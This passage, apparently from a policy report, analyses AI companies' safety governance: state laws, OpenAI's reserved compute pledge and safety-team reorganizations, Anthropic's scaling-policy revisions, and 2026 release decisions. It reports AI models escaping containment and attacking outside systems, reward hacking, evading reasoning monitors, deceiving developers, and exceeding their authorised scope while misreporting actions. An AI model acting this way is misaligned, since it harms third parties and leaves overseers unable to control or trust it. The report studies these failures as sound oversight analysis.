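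California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, and it makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large developer. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million. Its law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Both laws may have more influence through the work of answering investigators, and because a legal requirement is persuasive in arguments inside a company.

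Legal duties already seem to have affected what companies publish. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation because OpenAI's promise was specific enough to check.

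California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was by then investigating OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But a case about misleading safety claims could require OpenAI to produce internal records. A court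 could then compare the company's promises with its decisions, which no grader has been able to do.

Making companies liable for their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing Google DeepMind's two clauses on AI research would probably prefer the one without a number. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as violating a framework remains unclear, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. Legislators could reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU code does to some extent. Detailed legal requirements also worked better than general duties in the EU budget.

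The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could provide the first regular outside evidence of what companies do, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. What the audits cover will also matter. In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show that staff had skipped a required test, but not that the test was too weak to detect a dangerous model.

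## Safety teams and reserved resources at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. Ten months later it closed the team, and it has reorganized its safety staff several times since. Former employees have described the results to journalists and in court, which makes OpenAI the best-documented case of an AI company using a dedicated budget and accountable units.

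A single case can show that a company can announce a reserve of computing power and then refuse requests from the people it was meant for, but not how common this is or whether a better-protected reserve would have produced safer models. OpenAI may also look worse than its rivals partly because more of its former staff have talked to reporters.

### The promise of 20%

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power, so they needed chips as well as researchers.

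OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The commitment covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and it did not promise the whole amount to the Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

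*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, May 2024) reported that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20%. Kahn's half-dozen sources, all familiar with the team's work, said the team's share came out of OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

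The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that allowed it to take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The people who talked to Kahn may have been unusually unhappy, but others with similar complaints may have kept quiet. After resigning, Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

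Kahn does not report how often other teams' requests succeeded. If OpenAI was refusing nearly every team, the refusals may have reflected a general shortage of chips rather than a low regard for this team. But a reserve is most useful during a shortage, when every other team also has a good reason to want the chips.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's vote and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the beginning. If so, the dispute between Sutskever and Altman cannot be the whole explanation. A team with a properly protected computing budget would not have needed an influential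 advocate.

### What the pledge left open

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had 10,000 chips in July 2023. Under the most generous reading, the team's work would get 20% of them, or 2,000 chips, in each of the four years. If the 20% were instead a total for all four years, the work could get 5%, or 500 chips, each year. OpenAI could also provide 1%, or 100 chips, in each of the first three years and 17%, or 1,700 chips, in the last. The Superalignment team lasted less than a year, so on that schedule it would have had 100 chips throughout, and OpenAI would still have been on track to meet its commitment.

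Even under the most generous reading, the hypothetical company would reserve only a fifth of its original 10,000 chips. If it owned 100,000 chips by 2026, that would be 2% of its total.

| What a protected budget needs | What OpenAI's pledge provided |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount | A percentage, with no number of chips |
| A schedule | Four years, with no minimum for any one year |
| A definition of the work it pays for | Aligning superintelligence in 2023, but "safety efforts" across the company in 2024 |
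| Someone who controls it | No named holder |
| Protection from other uses | No disclosed rule against giving the chips to other teams |
| Public accounts | No promise to publish how much had been used |

The definition of OpenAI's 20% commitment changed after the team closed. In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI, in a letter on a US Senate website, what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. On 1 August, NDTV reported, Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before.

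The original announcement supports Altman on one point, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment, whereas Altman's phrase "safety efforts" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had described as separate work. If OpenAI counts routine product testing towards the 20%, that is principle dilution. Altman also omitted the limit to computing power secured by July 2023, so his version could be read as a larger promise. His post gave no figure for how much OpenAI had used.

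The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as written. To check, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much was used each year, and which projects used it. OpenAI could publish the last two as percentages without telling rivals how many chips it owns.

### Reorganizations from 2024 to 2026

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. Kahn reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by arguing for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop between safety work and the models under development. Their approach gave less weight to long-term theoretical research on future systems, which more testing of the next model does not replace.

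Less than ten days after closing the team, OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the full board (Fortune, 2024). The committee could raise safety concerns with the company's leaders, but it could not do the research that the 25 people had been hired to do.

That August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. AGI is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout. The figures are one critic's estimate, and people can reasonably disagree about whose work counts as AGI safety.

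OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The next month, it began to break up its AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that part of that team's work passed to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Miles Brundage, who was leaving the company, did not specify where the other staff would go.

A former employee named Campbell later testified about these closures (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI let the affected staff look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none with the work she wanted to do, and left. A company can therefore lose expertise by reassigning people, even if it dismisses nobody. Campbell dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but reports from the time date it to May and are probably more accurate.

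The mission alignment team lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July, a few days before the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his own departure, according to Gizmodo.

Executive oversight of safety and security also changed in 2026. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information, says that Altman stopped directly overseeing the two teams and handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman. The sourcing is thin, but the July reorganization is consistent with this account.

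In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganization as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change. The safety teams therefore report to managers who are also responsible for research on new models.

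Other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had joined less than a year earlier. Senior staff leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and the list does not show which departures concerned safety. But frequent changes of leader make a unit less accountable, because the person who made a promise may be gone before anyone can check whether it was kept.

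### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that models under test had escaped their controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was preparing for its initial public offering, described the change as streamlining.

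OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologized in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It said it now understood that the team had changed only in that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed it.

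Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, kept the original article and placed OpenAI's denial above it. In the update, Constantin notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject. Several outlets relayed the same Financial Times report, so their stories do not independently confirm it.

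The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest, since both describe separate leaders for separate risks. They differ on whether those leaders still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because people can share a manager without sharing a budget or staff, or producing a joint assessment. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That describes a real change in how the company organizes the work, whether or not it calls the people doing it a team.

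The work continued, since somebody must have tested Astra before OpenAI rated it "Critical" in September. It is unclear from the rating whether the new structure made that testing easier or harder.

### The case for putting safety staff in research teams

Chen argued that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This addresses a complaint that responsible AI staff have made in interviews for years, that product teams consult them too late to change much.

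Suppose a company trains a model for ten weeks and releases it four weeks later. A separate safety team that receives the finished model may discover that it readily helps with hacking. The team can ask for filters or a delay, but the model has already been trained. A safety researcher who works with the training team could notice the problem in week three and have the engineers change the training data, without anyone needing to veto anything.

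Integration becomes more attractive as development speeds up. Chen wrote in the memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. If the gap between training and launch falls from four weeks to one, a team that needs three weeks for its tests can finish before launch only if it starts during training.

Alignment researchers also need to study the most capable models. In explaining a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers, OpenAI says that some alignment work depends on access to frontier models and a great deal of computing power, which outsiders find hard to obtain. A safety team inside the company can have the same difficulty if another department controls the models.

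When a specialist unit is responsible for safety, other staff may treat safety as that unit's job, as happened with gender specialists at some development banks. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the 2024 decision to move Superalignment researchers into the wider research organization instead of keeping them "cloistered". Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

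### The case for a separate safety unit

A manager responsible for both research and safety has to choose between them when they conflict. Holmström and Milgrom would predict that the manager will favor research if the company can measure it more easily than safety and rewards it more strongly. Glaese may well care about both, and OpenAI has not published how it judges or pays its vice presidents. But under this structure, one person resolves conflicts that two managers would have to argue out in front of someone senior.

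A separate unit can also see how risks combine. For example, a model might be fairly good at both breaking into computers and designing biological experiments. The cybersecurity lead might conclude that it could penetrate only poorly defended networks, while the biology lead concludes that it lacks unpublished data needed for a weapon. Both would rate the model below the threshold, but a poorly defended laboratory might hold the missing data. Someone has to read both assessments together to notice this. At OpenAI, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do so, which makes the loss of a separate head of preparedness less serious, although the company's leaders can overrule the group.

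Separate safety staff are also harder to move to other work. If ten safety researchers in a research team each spend two days a week fixing problems before a launch, the company still lists ten safety researchers but has only six researchers' worth of time left for safety research. The risk is greatest for long-term research, which seldom helps the next product and is easy to postpone.

The Superalignment team had its own name, mission and leaders but still could not get the chips it wanted. Its history supports giving a separate unit control over resources, but offers little support for the idea that separation alone is enough. It is also weak evidence against integration, because the team mainly researched future systems rather than reviewing the next launch.

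A company could put most of its safety staff in the teams that build models, and keep a small unit with its own computing power to repeat important tests and report to the board. The staff in those teams would have early influence, and the unit would have less reason to protect the launch date. This arrangement would cost more, and the two groups might argue over whose tests to trust, though their disagreements could be useful to the board.

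Anthropic has moved part of the checking outside management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust influences who reviews the company's risk reports, but does not have a say in every launch. Google DeepMind has been less clear about who could stop a release. These facts do not establish how safety staff at the three companies fare when they disagree with the people building the models.

### How to tell whether integration is working

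OpenAI could count and publish the hours that staff spend on safety research and testing before and after the merger. This would be better evidence than organization charts or the number of people with "safety" in their titles, and it would not reveal technical secrets. The hours should hold steady or rise if integration works as Chen intends. If they fall around each launch and never recover, product work is taking up that time.

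The company could also record when safety staff first get access to each model and how much computing power they have for testing. If Chen is right, integrating safety teams should give them earlier access. A company that integrated its teams but still gave testers the model only a week before launch would have given up the independence of a separate unit for little benefit.

Influence over decisions is harder to measure. A fall in the number of launches that safety staff delay or stop could mean that they fixed the problems during training, or that they stopped objecting because their manager wanted to launch. An outside laboratory could help to distinguish these explanations by testing a sample of released models. If objections fall and the tests find fewer problems, integration is probably working, but if the tests find as many problems as before, staff are missing them or keeping quiet.

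It would also help to know who sets the safety leads' pay, who can dismiss them, and whether they can take a disagreement to the board without their manager's permission. For each contested launch, OpenAI could record what the safety staff recommended, who made the decision and why. Such a record would be especially informative for the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

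## Training and release decisions under safety thresholds

In September 2026, OpenAI decided because of its own safety tests not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch within weeks. Few such decisions are public. In other cases, a company has met the safety requirement and gone ahead, rewritten the requirement before it applied, or given users access to a model without asking the reviewers. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies.

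### A test in India without approval

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major new models before either company released them. Late that year Microsoft ran a small trial in India that mixed answers from an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in June 2024 that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it heard about the trial. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

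The gate worked only if Microsoft's staff recognised a small trial as a release and asked for permission. They already had the model and could connect it to the search engine themselves. A company can make a gate harder to avoid by configuring its systems to keep every model from outside users, however few, until reviewers record their approval.

### Anthropic's launch requirement in May 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy specified a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each capability threshold, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

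The company first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had neither established nor ruled out that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and they launched the model with the stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The deployment safeguards mainly targeted people with modest resources and expertise who wanted chemical or biological weapons.

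Anthropic credits the policy with making this happen. It says its large and growing workforce understood that the safeguards mattered and worked on them faster because the policy made them a condition for launching a model. The company also describes the burden on its operations as reasonable.

The dates fit this account. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic publicly described the ASL-3 safeguards its teams were already building. It planned to vary access by type of user, filter conversations as they happened, check them afterwards for misuse, and respond quickly when someone found a way round the filters. Because the work had begun by October, the teams could have a filter ready by May. If the company had waited until May to decide it wanted one, it would have had to choose between a long delay and launching without it.

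Anthropic's leaders might have built the filters even without a policy, since they had founded the company largely out of concern about such risks. Other developers added similar filters for biological weapons. The policy may therefore have affected the filters' timing and quality more than whether Anthropic built them.

The company also narrowed ASL-3's security standard, which was meant to prevent theft of the model, just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, along with any insider working for a foreign state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both. The new wording excluded, for example, a skilled engineer planning to copy and sell the model without any government's involvement, whom the old wording did not clearly exclude.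 Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could stop such a person, but the timing makes it harder to say that Anthropic fully held the release to its original safety requirements.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and so could have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most.

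The three-day delay probably endangered nobody, and few companies have published their own lapses in such detail. Anthropic responded by extending the testing interval to six months, because it said rushing made the tests worse. It also began tracking the missing techniques systematically. Both changes are defensible, but only the tracking made the testing stricter.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

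Early versions of the policy required Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model if it could not provide the necessary safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to doing this unilaterally. Anthropic gave three interdependent reasons for the change.

The thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that a model posed little risk, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results remained ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

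Ambiguity alone does not require a company to give up a promise to pause. In 2025 Anthropic handled it by adding safeguards whenever it could not rule out the danger. That approach works as long as the company can provide the safeguards, and Anthropic's other reasons for giving up the promise concern what happens when it can't.

The safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for the higher levels included protecting a model against theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, calls this level of security "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models reached those levels. It says that American policy instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety.

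A company that kept the old promise might therefore have had to pause indefinitely because of a model that was only possibly dangerous, while its competitors carried on. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the purpose of the policy. Openly withdrawing the promise, rather than quietly weakening a definition, has the advantage of letting outsiders see what they have lost.

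The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it dropped the promise before finding out whether it would have to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges. A less drastic revision might have kept the promise for safeguards that one company can provide alone and dropped it only for those that need a government's help. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, but it presents the first list as plans rather than promises.

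### Roadmaps, risk reports and later versions

Version 3.0 added two documents intended to maintain the pressure that the launch requirement had created. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but not binding, and promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems.

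Less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The goal of launching the projects set a target for an activity instead of a result, as aid agencies' gender action plans often did. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which should be a better test.

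Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain what its models can do, how people could misuse them, how the models themselves could cause harm, and how well safeguards address these dangers. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a complete or nearly complete version of a report. None of the models available in February 2026 required this review, but Anthropic was already testing the process.

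A risk report could reveal much more about a company's reasoning than a pass-or-fail result. But a company can publish a worrying report and launch the model anyway, and one that releases models every few weeks could launch several between reports. Anthropic partly addressed the gap between reports in May by revising how it updates its risk assessment when an individual model warrants it.

It published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026:

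- Version 3.0, in February, replaced the promise to pause with the new system of plans, roadmaps and reports.
- Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its role in external reviews and required the company to brief it regularly.
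- Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for making new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 followed in July.

The clarification in version 3.1 shows how much a threshold can depend on a definition. The threshold referred to AI that would compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first.

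Suppose an advance takes 12 months: researchers work for six months, then wait six more for experiments to run on the company's chips. A model that doubles their productivity cuts the first part to three months. The advance now takes nine months, so progress is only a third faster (12/9). The model would cross the threshold under the reading that Anthropic rejected, but fall well short of it under the one it confirmed.

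In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Judging whether a new model is more capable than an old one is much easier than judging whether it has crossed a disputed threshold, so the requirement to report no longer depends on the hardest judgement.

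In March Anthropic also published an update to its rules against retaliation, which better protects employees who want to report a breach of the policy. It added new reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might violate the policy. Responsible AI staff said in interviews that the person who had to object near a launch was often junior and unprotected, and these changes could help with that problem.

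### How a "Critical" rating changed the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Such a model is dangerous even before release, so its safeguards have to be in place during development.

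On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and experts' views, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

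By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to give the rating outright. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

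In the same announcement, OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because Astra didn't refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring. OpenAI also placed tempting but forbidden shortcuts in simulated tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to use them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

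OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. It initially reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to follow with a wider programme for defenders. The safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a flagged task would stop for software developers who connect to the model directly.

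The rating therefore changed the timing of the release, what OpenAI built beforehand and who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. It gave no one outside the company a say in whether the safeguards were good enough, and there are reasons to doubt that they were. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors that read this reasoning. OpenAI stressed that these tests were artificial and that Astra otherwise violated restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

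The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later reached a less favourable view. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour there may not predict what it would do elsewhere. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the model's launch.

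### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, several AI models caused trouble before reaching any release gate. During internal training and testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and took unrequested actions on government websites. Anthropic's models also entered other organizations' systems during tests. In general, the models were pursuing their assigned tasks and used other people's systems to complete them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to earn it by cheating.

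OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those it used for customers at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its research systems lacked these safeguards. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Outside companies that OpenAI's researchers could accidentally expose to the model were therefore less protected from it than customers were.

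The company responded by stopping work at several points over the next two months.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | A check that each type of work could safely resume |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
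| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| From late September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Proof that its fixes worked, and further attempts to break them |

During the August measures, OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. It said it had not paused all research, all training or any customer product as a whole, although news reports sometimes described the measures as a halt to AI development. When it moved research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety.

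OpenAI reported that these changes were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for the 20% that OpenAI promised it in 2023 and carry on with their own work, but under the new rule they cannot start a training run that uses tools unless they also provide the computing power to monitor it.

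OpenAI also required new models to pass an alignment test before its own staff could use them. For the most serious alerts during training, it expected teams to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September this arrangement failed. A research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside service. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand, five times the half-hour limit.

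Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites, and within hours it announced the September pause. The agents had gathered and reposted public information, and the company knew of no leak of private data. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one.

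Anthropic took a similar course, although its policy did not require it to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing systems by default.

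Both companies paused after an incident had already done damage, not because of a capability threshold alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he thought serious preventive controls were still missing and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. A gate before training would have to check the security of the environment as well as the model, because nobody can fully test a model that does not exist yet. The World Bank's loan clearance had the opposite gap, since its checks were strongest before a project started and weakened afterwards.

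### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

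Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved its newest model because it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported the actions it had taken.

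These faults are more dangerous together. When an assistant deletes files it was not supposed to touch, the user can restore them from a backup if the assistant admits the deletion. If it reports that it only tidied a folder, the user may not discover the loss until the backup is gone too.

These errors also matter more in a model that works alone for longer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions with each action. The chance that it does so at least once is about 5% in a task of 50 actions (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 39% in a task of 500. A model that takes on tasks ten times as long therefore needs a much lower error rate to be as safe per task as the one it replaces. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be more independent, and its results had gotten worse.

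Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's scores, where the bar was, or whether it set the bar before seeing the results. It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework it would fall to the chief executive or a designate, but nobody outside knows whether the safety staff recommended cancelling, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the board took part. If Jain's staff recommended cancelling and the executives accepted, the case would be good evidence that safety staff still have influence after their move into the research organization. If the executives acted mainly because of the week's bad publicity, it would provide little evidence about the gate.

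Using the previous model as the standard prevents a company from getting worse, but that model may not have been safe enough. The UK institute's findings, which came out on the same day as the cancellation, were about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was using as its benchmark.

The cancellation hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the cancellation. Its customers already had a new model, so the company lost an improvement rather than its place in the market. It also kept the base model, which it planned to use for later versions once it had corrected the faults.

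### Should a company make this decision alone?

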